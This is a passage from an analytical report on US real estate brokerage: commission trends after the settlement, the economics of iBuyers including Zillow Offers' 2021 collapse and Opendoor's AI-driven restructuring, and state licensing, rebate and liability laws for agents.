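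The mortgage explains who pays better than it explains the amount. A buyer whose seller will cover 2.5% gains little by haggling the agent down to 2%, and Inman (2025), summarizing a Redfin report, noted that buyers were less likely to negotiate than sellers, 45.9% of whom hadn't tried. *Why today’s market is driving up buyer agent commissions* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports a Consumer Policy Center finding that most buyer's agents still ask for 2.5% to 3%. Local custom seems to matter a good deal. In the Fed's data, about half of the New York area's listings in 2022 offered exactly 2%, while the usual offer in much of the country was 3%, a difference that the cost of showing a house can't account for.

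The custom of charging 5% or 6% may be weakening. In RISMedia's 2024 survey, the share of agents whose average total commission was exactly 5% or 6% fell from 70% in 2022–23 to 59% the next year and 52% after the rules changed in August 2024. Most of the decline came before the change.

Redfin's preferred explanation is the slow market. In June 2025 there were over 500,000 more sellers than buyers, and a seller with one offer will not risk losing it over the agent's fee. An agent in Austin, Texas, told Redfin that most buyer's agents there were asking for 3%, up from 2.5% to 2.75% before the settlement. Builders were paying 3% or more on new houses, which put pressure on owners selling nearby. Conditions in 2026 have been no better for sellers. Lin (2026) reported in *Redfin signals a shift in power to buyers* that 21.1% of sellers cut their asking price in the four weeks to September 20,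 the highest share for that time of year since Redfin began counting in 2022. Larsen (2026) reported in *Pending Sales Bottom Out as Mortgage Rates Return to 7% Range* that pending sales have since reached a 12-year low.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on what agents say, and nobody can test it until the market favors sellers again. If it is right, sellers with several offers will then start refusing to pay buyers' agents, and buyers will have to decide whether an agent is worth $10,000 of their own money. A few buyers seem to have decided already that one is not. Duarte and Zhang found that the share of buyers without an agent rose by about 1.7% (presumably percentage points) after the settlement, and slightly more in states that had not required agreements before. They found no move to discount brokers. Buyers and sellers who hired an agent became a little more likely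 to choose an experienced one, which may have taken some work from the newcomers attracted by high fees. NAR's own surveys show no decline so far in buyers' use of agents.

Two years may also be too short a test, because commission rates change slowly. At the pace of the three decades before the settlement, a 25% fall would take more than fifty years. The forecasters wrongly expected the new rules to break that pattern quickly. Kim's forecast is harder to judge because it concerns a market in which the two fees are truly separate, and most American sellers still pay both.

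## Companies that buy homes by algorithm and the closure of Zillow Offers

The new commission rules did not change the usual way of selling, in which an owner lists a house and waits for a buyer. Companies known as iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", tried to remove the wait by buying houses from owners for cash and reselling them. Opendoor, founded in San Francisco in 2014, began this business, and Offerpad, Redfin and Zillow followed. They price houses with software and can make an offer within hours. An owner who accepts needs no listing agent or open house, and for a few years iBuyers looked like the most serious threat that agents had faced.

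An iBuyer is also a middleman, but it buys the house itself and so takes a risk that agents avoid. If it pays too much, it can lose money on the resale, while an agent who misjudges a price loses some time and perhaps a commission.

### From an online form to a second sale

The owner enters an address online and answers questions about the condition of the house. The company then runs an automated valuation model. The simplest kind is a regression, which is a formula fitted to past sales:

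log(price) = b₁ × area + b₂ × age + b₃ × garage + … + m + e

Each b is the value of one feature, m is the general price level in that zip code and quarter, and e is everything the recorded features leave out, such as the view, the state of the house next door and the smell in the basement. The formula uses the logarithm of the price, so each b is roughly a percentage. If b₃ is 0.04, a garage adds about 4% to the price. The software picks the values that best fit thousands of past sales and applies them to the house being priced. Companies use more complicated models, but every model has an e for whatever its data leave out.

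Zillow's Zestimate only estimates what a house is worth today. An iBuyer also has to forecast what the house will sell for in a few months, and it subtracts its costs and a margin from that price to set its offer.

If the owner accepts, the company usually inspects the house and takes the cost of repairs off the price. It also charges a service fee in place of an agent's commission. The owner picks a closing date, which can be a couple of weeks away, and the company pays with its own cash and money borrowed against its houses. Contractors then paint, replace carpets and fix anything a buyer's inspector would object to.

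The company then sells the house through the MLS and commonly pays the buyer's agent. The house is sold twice instead of once, and agents usually take part in the second sale.

### The margin on a $300,000 house

Suppose the software correctly values a house at $300,000. The company offers 3.6% less, or $289,200, and charges a 7% fee. Both figures are typical of the early iBuyers studied in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020). The company also deducts the estimated cost of repairs, which can be left out of the calculation if the estimate is correct. It owns the house for 100 days at an annual cost of 5.3% of the house's value, the rate used in the Boston commission study. Reselling is assumed to cost 5% in commissions and 1% in closing costs.

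| | Resale at $300,000 after 100 days | Price falls 3% | Price falls 3% and resale takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale price | $300,000 | $291,000 | $291,000 |
| Purchase price | −$289,200 | −$289,200 | −$289,200 |
| Fee from the owner | +$20,200 | +$20,200 | +$20,200 |
| Cost of holding the house | −$4,400 | −$4,400 | −$8,700 |
| Commissions on resale | −$15,000 | −$14,600 | −$14,600 |
| Closing costs | −$3,000 | −$2,900 | −$2,900 |
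| Left over | $8,600 | $100 | −$4,200 |

The company keeps 2.9% of the resale price when all goes well, so a 3% fall in price takes practically all of it. The third column is the more realistic bad case, because houses tend to sell slowly when prices are falling. Whatever is left also has to pay for staff, software and advertising. The example is in the right range for Opendoor, the largest iBuyer. Its contribution margin, which is what remains after the direct costs of each house, was between 1.0% and 5.8% of revenue in the five quarters to June 2026, according to its results release, *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026).

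The owner receives about $269,000 after the fee. An ordinary sale at $300,000 with a 5% commission would have left $285,000. Both figures are before repairs and closing costs, so the owner in effect pays $16,000 for a quick and certain sale. A family that has to start a new job in another state next month may think that a fair price, but one with no deadline probably won't.

### What iBuyers did in five markets

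Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru used deeds from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. Their main sample, which they matched with MLS listings, runs from 2013 to 2018. iBuyers often buy through companies with names like "OD Arizona D LLC", so the researchers first had to identify which buyers and sellers were Opendoor or one of its rivals. They found more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales.

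The companies' share of home sales in Phoenix rose from less than 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018. It reached about 4% in Las Vegas and Gwinnett County, and about 2% in Dallas and Orlando. They mostly bought fairly new houses on small lots for between $100,000 and $250,000. Matvos told Vanek Smith and Ma (2021), in the radio report *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit*, that the companies had concentrated in certain places, such as Phoenix and Atlanta.

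Owners who sold to an iBuyer were about 27 percentage points less likely to have listed the house on the MLS. Those who skipped it avoided a wait that averaged 91 days for listings that sold, and the risk of not finding a buyer, since only about 70% of ordinary listings sold within a year.

On average the companies resold houses for about 5% more than they had paid, before counting the seller's fee or any of the companies' costs. Buchak and colleagues split this spread into two parts by comparing each house with others that had the same recorded features and sold in the same zip code and quarter. iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers, about $9,000 on the average house, and sold for 1.6% more than other sellers, about $4,000. The same resale premium on the $300,000 house would add about $4,500 to a company's margin.

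Buchak and colleagues argued that iBuyers' discount did not come from buying worse houses, because worse houses would also have resold for less. The iBuyers' houses resold for more, though the companies seldom made large renovations. The researchers inferred renovations from the wording of listings, which would miss a coat of paint or a new carpet, but these seem unlikely to account for a gap of 5%.

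The data, which end before the pandemic, also cover a favorable period for iBuyers. Part of their higher return came from rising prices, which gave them about 1.5 percentage points a year more than the typical owner gained. A study of the same companies in 2022 would have found much worse results.

### The houses that iBuyers avoided

Recorded features and local price trends explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of houses that iBuyers bought or sold, compared with 68% for other houses. Other buyers evidently used information missing from the database, which a house's owner usually has too.

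This exposes the company to adverse selection, in which the less informed side of a trade ends up with the worse goods. For example, three houses might look identical in the records but be worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The software offers $289,200 for each. The owner of the best house would lose almost 10% and refuses. The owner of the middle one accepts because they are in a hurry, and the owner of the worst one accepts because the offer is more than the house is worth. The company has bought two houses worth an average of $290,000, so its average discount has shrunk from $10,800 to $800.

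Careful inspection would solve most of this, but it takes time, and owners pay iBuyers for speed. iBuyers instead protected themselves by choosing houses that were easy to price. Buchak and colleagues used sales from before the companies existed to predict which houses a formula would price badly. Even in the markets they had entered, iBuyers bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price. Among the houses they did buy, they earned less on those that were harder to price.

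The companies also avoided slow-selling houses, and bought none with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. The owners of those houses would have valued a quick offer most, but an empty house costs money every week, and a leaking roof can go unnoticed.

A Fortune (2021) commentary on Zillow's withdrawal gave agents' knowledge of their local markets as one reason their fees are so slow to change. The pricing results partly support this, since much of what makes a house valuable is local and unrecorded. However, sellers in Madison and on the Stanford campus got about as much without an agent as with one, so owners seem to have much of this knowledge themselves. Local knowledge therefore explains why software had trouble buying houses better than it explains why owners hire agents.

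### A ceiling of about one sale in five

To see which of these obstacles mattered most, Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market. Owners in the model are content with their houses until they need to move. Some need to move quickly. Each can own only one house at a time, so they have to sell before they can buy. They can list the house and wait for a buyer, or sell to an iBuyer almost at once for less. The iBuyer can own many houses, but it has only a rough idea of their quality and leaves them empty until they sell.

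The researchers set the model's values to match what they had seen in the data, such as the discount, the time to resale and the iBuyers' share of sales. As a check, they compared what happened to prices and selling times when iBuyers arrived in the model and in the real markets, and the two agreed well. They then changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
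| None | About 5% |
| Company can't tell good houses from bad ones with the same records | Just above 1% |
| Company knows the exact value but is slow to close | Close to zero |
| Company can rent the houses out while it looks for buyers | Nearly three times as high |
| Perfect technology | About 20% |

Even with perfect pricing technology, iBuyers would reach only about a fifth of the market, because an accurate price doesn't reduce the cost of holding an empty house. An ordinary seller keeps living in the house while it is for sale, but an iBuyer gets no use from it and has to recover that loss through a lower offer, which only impatient owners will accept. Demand for the service also disappears in a very hot market, where owners can sell in a week without accepting a lower price.

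The 20% comes from a model fitted to five fast-growing markets in a good period, so it is only a rough limit. The model assumes that the companies keep reselling through ordinary listings, and Buchak and colleagues thought that better ways of matching buyers to houses could raise the figure. It is several times the share iBuyers reached in Phoenix, and even if a fifth of sales went to companies that resell through the MLS, agents would still have plenty of work.

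The abstract of the paper's newest revision no longer gives the 5% figure and mentions only a positive gross spread. It adds a comparison with cars, which dealers have long bought and resold. Cars are more alike than houses and easier to price, and dealers can move them to where the buyers are.

### Zillow Offers from 2018 to 2021

Zillow announced in April 2018 that it would start buying houses, first in Phoenix and Las Vegas. Until then, most of its revenue had come from advertising by agents. In February 2019 Rich Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive, and Zillow told shareholders that within three to five years the new business could bring in $20 billion a year from about 5,000 houses a month. Its total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an iBuyer counts the full price of every house it resells as revenue, even if it makes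 no profit on the sale.

The business, called Zillow Offers, lost money from the start. It stopped buying for a few weeks when the pandemic began, and its part of the company lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020. House prices then rose at a record pace, which should have helped a company that owned houses, but the unit still lost about $118 million in the first half of 2021.

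Prices rose faster that spring than Zillow had forecast, so it earned more than planned on each house it resold but lost many other houses to competitors who offered more. It was also buying far fewer houses than Opendoor. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had responded with a plan called Project Ketchup, under which they raised offers, often above what the company's pricing staff thought right, and cut back on repairs. Zillow had already begun using the Zestimate as its opening offer on many houses.

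Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second, but sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On October 17, Bloomberg reported that the company would make no new offers for the rest of the year. On November 1, news broke that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and the next day it announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

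Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter, reducing the recorded value of its houses because it expected to sell them for less than it had paid. That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter, or 8% of its average selling price. The whole unit lost $422 million before tax in the quarter. Some newspapers used a figure of $381 million, which leaves out interest and a few other costs. The unit lost $881 million over the full year.

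### Why Zillow lost so much

Barton blamed the closure on forecasting, telling investors that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe, as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). On the same call, Zillow (2021) explained that it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and had aimed to be within two percentage points, but had missed in both directions. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that "COVID broke our models".

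House prices rose more slowly in the summer of 2021 than in the spring, and a slowdown is enough to hurt an iBuyer. If a company expects prices to rise 1.5% a month, it will plan to resell a $300,000 house for about $318,000 four months later and will bid accordingly. If prices rise only 0.5% a month, the house sells for about $306,000. The $12,000 shortfall is more than the entire margin in the earlier example, even though the house has gained value.

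Forecast error explains the loss on each house well, but not why Zillow bought so many houses. Opendoor was buying in many of the same cities, with the same recent history to learn from, and took no comparable write-down that quarter. Mike DelPrete, an analyst who follows these companies, found that Opendoor and Offerpad had lowered their offers relative to the market during the summer as price growth slowed, while Zillow kept raising its own.

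The managers' decision to bid higher explains much of that difference. The reports of Project Ketchup came mainly from current and former insiders, who had reasons to blame their bosses, but the purchase figures support their accounts. In Buchak and colleagues' model, iBuyers find it hard to buy in a hot market because owners can sell quickly without them. Yet Zillow bought two and a half times as many houses as in the previous quarter during one of the hottest markets on record, most likely because owners noticed that it was paying too much.

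Adverse selection probably made this worse. Owners who received offers from two or three iBuyers could take the highest, which tended to be the one with the largest mistake in the owner's favor. Zillow never published figures that would separate the houses it had misjudged from those it had bought before the market slowed. Hidden defects are a steady problem, so they can't explain a swing from unexpectedly high profits per house to large losses within a few months, but they help explain why the business had so little room for other mistakes.

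Zillow first attributed the October pause to a shortage of workers and materials that had left it with a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). The shortage was real. Revenue was $1.2 billion that quarter against an expected $1.45 billion, and Zillow blamed the shortage for most of the gap. But at 5.3% a year, an extra month's delay on a $387,000 house costs about $1,700, a small part of the $31,000 write-down. The backlog did more damage by keeping houses in stock after the forecasts used to price them were out of date.

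The amount of money at risk explains why Zillow quit instead of fixing its model. If the 9,680 houses cost as much on average as those it was selling, Zillow spent about $3.7 billion on them in three months. A 3% error on that sum is more than $110 million, while the company's main business, mostly advertising, earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter. Barton said that expanding further would bring too much "earnings and balance-sheet volatility" and that the service reached only a small portion of customers. It had little chance of reaching many more. In its year-end shareholder letter, Zillow (2022) counted 6.1 million existing-home sales in 2021, so its record quarter amounted to about 0.6% of the market.

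Stanford's business school reported that Seru, who co-wrote the iBuyer study, was not surprised that Zillow Offers closed. The study's first draft, from 2019, described the trade-off between speed and accurate pricing two years before Zillow ran into it. But the study didn't predict that Zillow in particular would fail, and Opendoor, which faced the same trade-off, is still in business.

### Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin after Zillow

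Opendoor had been cautious about prices but not about how many houses it bought. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 15,181, more than Zillow, and sold about 6,000. Most of these houses sold well in early 2022. Then mortgage rates roughly doubled within the year, sales slowed, and prices slipped in many of the western cities where iBuyers were busiest. Avoiding Zillow's mistake had protected Opendoor for about a year, but it lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022 and about $1.4 billion over the full year.

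Offerpad, which is much smaller, made a small profit in 2021 and lost about $150 million in 2022. Redfin started buying houses in 2017 but never did so on a large scale. It closed the unit, RedfinNow, in November 2022, in a round of layoffs that cut 13% of its staff. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, thought the business tied up too much money for the risk. Redfin and Zillow later agreed to refer sellers who wanted a cash offer to Opendoor, so they could earn money from those sellers without owning any houses.

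The two remaining large iBuyers have shrunk a great deal. *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that Offerpad's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.1 million, below the $90 million to $100 million it had forecast in August. It closed 324 transactions. The company reduced its purchases because mortgage rates rose quickly late in the quarter. That is sensible for a company with thin margins, but it means iBuyers tend to withdraw when owners find it hardest to sell any other way.

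### Opendoor's new management and its AI

By the summer of 2025 Opendoor was buying very few houses. Its chief executive, Carrie Wheeler, left that August, and Kaz Nejatian, who came from the online shopping company Shopify, took over in mid-September. Nejatian told investors that the old Opendoor had "kind of lost its way", according to Real Estate News' *Opendoor ‘lost its way,’ but new CEO sees better times ahead* (2025). When the company reported a $90 million loss that November, the interim finance chief attributed it to "the old Opendoor", according to The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era* (2025).

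Nejatian promised to rebuild Opendoor as a software and AI company that would break even by the end of 2026, measured over the following twelve months. Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) set the target in terms of "adjusted net income", which leaves out items such as pay in company stock. On the accompanying call, Opendoor (2025) said that AI would help identify the repairs a house needed and that the company would do standard inspections before making offers. It would bid more for good houses likely to sell quickly and be stricter with risky ones.

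This plan fits the iBuyer study closely, though Opendoor may not have drawn on it. Inspecting a house before making an offer narrows the gap between what the seller and the company know about it, but slows the process somewhat. Software that can spot a worn roof in a video might reduce the e in the pricing formula with little delay. Better bids for houses that are easy to sell steer the company toward the part of the market iBuyers had always preferred.

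The results looked good for three quarters, as Opendoor bought more houses each quarter and its costs fell. It spent $3,000 on operations for each purchase in the second quarter of 2026, down from $8,400 a year earlier. The old figure would have used up nearly all of the $8,600 margin on the $300,000 house. Opendoor also signed 6,908 contracts to buy houses while spending $5 million on marketing, compared with $81 million in the second quarter of 2022, the last time it signed more than 6,000.

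| Quarter | Houses bought | Houses sold | Value of houses owned at end | For sale over 120 days | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | $1.53 billion | 36% | $29 million |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | $1.05 billion | 51% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | $0.93 billion | 33% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | $1.14 billion | 10% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | $1.85 billion | 9% | $162 million |
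| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | $2.57 billion | 18% | $218 million |

The net losses make the business look worse than it was in two periods. Of the $1,096 million lost in late 2025, $933 million was an accounting charge for retiring debt, and $239 million of the losses in the first half of 2026 was pay in stock. The share of houses that had been for sale for over 120 days makes the business look better than it was, because that share falls when a company buys thousands more houses, even if the ones it already had are no easier to sell.

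In August 2026 Nejatian told investors that Opendoor's path to profit did not depend on a housing market recovery and would work even if the margin on each house declined. Three months later Opendoor said it was behind on its profit goal and blamed a slower housing market, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). Its gross margin had dropped from 9.7% to 3.7% in one quarter, and it had written down its houses by $53 million. Its shares fell nearly 23% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops Nearly 23% After Q3 Filing* (2026).

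Like Zillow in 2021, Opendoor bought far more houses than it sold as the market turned, but the pattern is milder so far. Opendoor bought 1.8 houses for each one it sold in the quarter, while Zillow had bought 3.2. Opendoor's write-down was about 2% of the value of its houses, compared with roughly 8% of the value of Zillow's purchases. But Opendoor still owned $2.57 billion of houses at the end of September. A further 3% fall in their value would cost it $77 million, twice its gross profit for the quarter.

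Opendoor's figures are decent evidence that software has made buying a house cheaper, although they don't separate the effect of AI from ordinary cost cutting. They provide no evidence that the software forecasts prices better. Opendoor's margin fell when mortgage rates rose, and detailed data on roofs and kitchens doesn't help predict mortgage rates. AI might in time push an iBuyer's market share toward the 20% in Buchak and colleagues' model, but Opendoor's 2,728 sales in the third quarter were well under 1% of the American market.

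Opendoor has also begun to offer a program, Cash Now, More Later, that it says puts substantially less of its money at risk on each house. The owner gets part of the money at once and may get more after Opendoor resells the house. This should also reduce adverse selection, because an owner who hides a bad foundation shares in the loss when a buyer's inspector finds it. But owners lose some of the certainty that made the cash offer attractive, because the total they receive depends on how well someone else sells the house through the MLS, as it does with a listing agent.

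## Licensing laws and liability for mistakes

Opendoor generally needs no real estate license to buy a house for itself, because license laws cover people who act for someone else. These laws matter more to a company whose website or AI program would do an agent's work for an owner. Agents also owe legal duties to their clients, who can sue if something goes wrong, and it is less clear whom a client would sue if a program made the mistake. Frey and Osborne left regulation out of their estimates, so these laws could explain why the estimates have not come true, but how much they explain depends on what they prevent.

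### Acting for someone else, for pay

All fifty states and the District of Columbia license real estate agents. According to the California Department of Real Estate's *Government Regulation of Brokerage Transactions*, California passed the first license law in 1917, the courts struck it down, and a 1919 replacement survived. The department counts the organized real estate industry among the strongest supporters of licensing.

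Section 10131 of the California Business and Professions Code defines a broker as someone who does certain things "for another or others" for pay or in the hope of it, regardless of the form or timing of the payment. These include offering property for sale, looking for buyers or sellers, obtaining listings and negotiating a sale. The list in section 1101.002 of the Texas Occupations Code is longer, and also covers helping someone locate a property and giving a written opinion of a property's price in the ordinary course of business, as long as the opinion is not called an appraisal.

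Owners who sell their own houses need no license because they are not acting for anyone else. A friend who helps for free isn't a broker and doesn't need one either. Section 10133 of the California code exempts lawyers serving a client and anyone who holds the owner's power of attorney. Texas exempts lawyers too, but someone with a power of attorney may conduct only three transactions a year without a license. Texas also exempts a builder's employees who sell the houses it has built.

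In California, doing a broker's work without a license is illegal, and a customer who pays an unlicensed person to do it commits a misdemeanor.

Read literally, these definitions would cover a lot of software. A search site that charged buyers would be helping them locate property, and a program that sold owners a report on what to ask for their houses would be giving a written opinion of price. Whether the definitions cover such software therefore depends largely on what it means to act "for another", and two companies that ran websites for owners took that question to federal court.

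### Two websites without licenses

ForSaleByOwner.com charged owners a flat fee to advertise their houses. In 2001 and 2002 the California Department of Real Estate wrote to several such websites asking which broker's license they were operating under. Nobody at ForSaleByOwner.com had a license. California treated anyone who took an advance fee for advertising a house as a broker, but had exempted newspapers since 1959. The company sued, and the Institute for Justice (2003), a libertarian law firm, represented it for free.

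The judge's opinion, *ForSaleByOwner.com Corp. v. Zinnemann* (2004), rejected the company's broadest argument, that the state may not require a license to publish information about real estate. He held that the license law regulates a trade and affects speech only indirectly. But the company won on a narrower point. The Sacramento Bee and the Los Angeles Times both ran websites where owners could advertise houses for a flat fee. These sites offered much the same search tools and general advice as the company's, yet neither newspaper needed a license. The judge called the distinction "wholly arbitrary" and found no compelling reason for it.

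The ruling covered only the advance-fee rule as California had applied it to this one company, and left the rest of the license law in force. It depended on the undisputed facts that the company did not negotiate, contact buyers for its customers, give advice about particular sales or take a commission.

The New Hampshire case involved ZeroBrokerFees.com, a Massachusetts company that listed few New Hampshire houses because it feared prosecution. The state treats unlicensed brokerage as a misdemeanor for a person and a felony for a corporation. One of the company's two founders had already been named in a state investigation of a previous employer, ISoldMyHouse.com. That investigation began after the state's Realtors complained to the regulator.

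ZeroBrokerFees.com sued in 2006. The next year the state's real estate commission declared that the company needed no license, but a commissioner testified that such rulings would bind the commission only in later cases with identical facts. The judge therefore decided the question himself in *Skynet v. NH Real Estate Commission* (2008). He found that the company's business fitted the literal list of a broker's activities, since it listed houses for a fee and helped owners find buyers. But he interpreted "acting for another" to mean a relationship in which a broker owes a client loyalty, confidentiality and reasonable care, and a website that only passes on information has no such relationship with its customers.

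In earlier decisions, which the judge reviewed, the commission had required no license for a site that charged a flat fee for advertising and gave no advice, but had required one for a site that charged nothing in advance and earned a commission when the house sold. The complaint against ISoldMyHouse.com alleged that it had advised buyers and sellers, screened buyers, and boasted of having sold thousands of homes.

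In *Judge rules FSBO company can operate without real estate license* (2008), both sides told Inman they were pleased with the ruling. Two months later, New Hampshire added "electronic publications" to its licensing exemption for newspapers.

In *Leslie Rae Young v. Pete Ricketts*, a woman who sold online advertising services to owners challenged Nebraska's license law, and a federal appeals court sided with the state in 2016. But the California and New Hampshire rulings removed most of the legal risk for sites that only publish advertisements, such as FSBOMadison.com. Sales by owner kept declining after those rulings, so fear of license laws was probably not what had held these websites back.

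### Minimum service and rebate bans

Licensing laws also limit which services a licensed broker may sell and at what price. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department examined two such restrictions in *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (2007). Minimum-service laws list tasks that a broker must perform for a client, whether or not the client wants them. Rebate bans stop a buyer's agent from giving part of the commission back to the buyer.

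Eight states had minimum-service laws at the time: Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Missouri, Texas and Utah. Four others, Delaware, Ohio, Tennessee and Wisconsin, had passed versions that let customers decline the extra services, according to testimony that Inman (2007) reported. The two agencies worked out what the stricter kind cost the seller of an average house, then $271,263:

| What the seller buys | Cost |
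|---|---|
| MLS listing only, for $500, plus 2.5% to the buyer's agent | $7,282 |
| The same with the extra services the law requires | $7,382 to $8,782 |
| Full service at 5% | $13,563 |
| Full service at 6% | $16,275 |

The agencies estimated that the extra work required by the laws would probably add between $100 and $1,500 to the price of the cheaper option. At the top of that range, a seller who would otherwise have saved $6,281 compared with full service at 5% would still have saved $4,781. The seller would have lost less than a quarter of the saving and still had plenty of reason to choose the cheaper broker.

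Texas still has its minimum-service law, which requires little. A broker must pass on important information, answer the client's questions and present any offers. These duties apply whatever the broker charges, according to MetroTex's *What Minimum Services Are Required of You in a Real Estate Transaction?*, a Realtor association's guide for its members. An agent can't escape them by staying out of the negotiations, and may not tell the other side's agent to negotiate directly with the client. This keeps a flat-fee broker from dropping out once the house is in the MLS. But answering questions and forwarding offers are among the easier parts of the job to automate, so complying with the law may cost a broker less now than it did in 2007.

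Rebate bans interfere more directly with price. A buyer's agent who received half of a 5.1% commission on the same average house and rebated half of that share would have saved the buyer $3,459. Ten states banned such rebates in 2007, and Iowa banned them when a customer used two or more brokers. None of the people who spoke about the bans at the agencies' workshop, including those from the big brokerage chains, defended them.

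The Justice Department sued Kentucky's real estate commission over its ban in March 2005, and the commission agreed that July to stop enforcing it. While investigating, the department found a survey in which brokers explained why they wanted to keep the ban. One wrote that lifting it would start a bidding war, "lessen our profits and cheapen our 'so-called' profession". South Dakota and West Virginia dropped their bans after similar investigations.

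Federal antitrust law could apply to those bans because real estate commissions, made up largely of brokers, had imposed them, but it generally does not apply to bans passed by a legislature. In December 2021 the Consumer Federation of America (2021) still counted nine states with bans: Alabama, Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma, Oregon and Tennessee. It attributed the bans to Realtors' influence over state legislators, although NAR had taken no position. Louisiana, New Jersey and North Dakota had left the list since 2007. Tennessee was on the list even though its commission had voted in 2007 to suspend its rules.

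These laws protected agents' fees from some competition, but they are a poor explanation for why agents survived. Most states had neither kind of law, and agents did just as well there. Redfin could legally offer rebates in about forty states, but it stopped offering them everywhere.

### How technology companies got licenses

A company that wants to do more than advertise houses can hire people who already have licenses. ForSaleByOwner.com's lawyers complained that a California broker's license required up to two years of college-level study and thousands of dollars. That is a heavy burden for two founders who only want to run a website, but a minor expense for a company with investors. Redfin, REX and Opendoor all operated licensed brokerages.

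Zillow described itself for years as a media company, which was fair when agents paid it for advertising. It now also holds brokerage licenses, which let it take listings directly from the MLSs and suit its newer practice of charging agents a share of their commission at closing. The New Hampshire commission allowed fixed-price advertising without a license, but a share of the commission at closing is payment for finding a buyer. Federal law generally bans payments for referring customers when a mortgage is involved, but makes an exception for brokers who share a fee with one another.

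A licensed company has the same duties as any other brokerage, including supervising its agents and taking responsibility for their mistakes. Its customers also count as having used an agent, however much of the work its software did. License laws have therefore probably had some effect on how the industry is counted, since they push firms that might have replaced agents to employ them instead.

### What clients and buyers can sue for

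The best-known American case about agents' liability began with a house in Diablo, California, that Leticia Easton bought in 1976 for $170,000. It stood on fill that builders had not compacted properly. The ground slid soon after she moved in, cracking the driveway and warping the foundation. The sellers had known of earlier slides but had not told their agents. But the agents had seen warning signs. One had noticed netting on the slope and the other an uneven floor in the guest house, yet neither asked for a soil test.

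In *Easton v. Strassburger* (1984), a California appeals court ruled that a listing agent must make a reasonably competent inspection of a house and tell buyers about any important defect the inspection would reveal. Until then, a seller's agent in California had been required to disclose known defects but not to look for them. The court upheld the verdict against the listing brokerage, Valley of California. The jury had awarded the buyer, Easton, $197,000 and put 5% of the blame on the brokerage and 65% on the sellers. The brokerage's share was $9,850, but California law then let an injured person collect an entire award from any one of the negligent parties.

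Insurers reacted by changing the policies they sold to agents. In 1985 the legislature wrote a narrower version of the duty into law, requiring a visual inspection of the parts of the property an agent can reasonably reach, and gave buyers two years to sue. It said that the ruling's vagueness had unsettled insurers and agents, and that it wanted insurance to remain available for injured buyers. Many states have much weaker rules than California. In Texas, an agent who passes on a seller's false statement is liable only if the agent knew it was false.

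Agents can also face legal claims over their own statements. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016), a buyer had paid $12.25 million for a Malibu mansion that the listing agent's flyer described as having about 15,000 square feet of living space. Public records showed fewer than 10,000. Because the buyer's agent worked for the same brokerage, the California Supreme Court held that the listing agent owed the buyer the same duties as the brokerage did, including a duty to find out and disclose the house's size.

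A third kind of claim is that the agent put someone else's interests ahead of the client's. New Hampshire law, for example, lists a licensee's duties as loyalty, obedience, disclosure, confidentiality, reasonable care, diligence and accounting for the client's money. A seller's agent who told a buyer that the seller was desperate to move would breach the duty of confidentiality. Clients can sue over a breach, and regulators can suspend or revoke the agent's license.

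The federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 also makes agents liable to people who are not their clients. It bans discrimination in housing by race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or the presence of children. An agent breaks it by showing houses in different neighborhoods to Black and white buyers who have the same budget. The newspaper Newsday sent pairs of testers to agents on Long Island, New York, and reported in 2019 that Black testers were treated worse than white testers 49% of the time. A brokerage is normally liable for its agents' violations, even if it knew nothing about them.

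### What the insurance premium implies

Brokerages and agents buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers the cost of defending and settling claims of professional mistakes. More than a dozen states, including Colorado and Tennessee, require it. Policies usually exclude fraud and often limit coverage for discrimination. Insurers publish little about how often clients sue, so the risk is hard to measure directly.

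The price of the insurance gives a rough idea of what liability costs an agent. Coverage commonly costs a few hundred dollars a year. If it costs $500 and the agent completes nine transaction sides, as the typical Realtor did in 2025, that is about $56 a side, or 0.6% of the $10,000 fee for one side of the sale of the $400,000 house. Insurers need to collect more than they expect to pay out, so the average cost of insured claims is probably lower. This leaves out the claims that policies exclude, the part of each loss that agents pay themselves, and the time they spend on paperwork to avoid being sued. Even if these tripled the cost, it would be under 2% of the fee.

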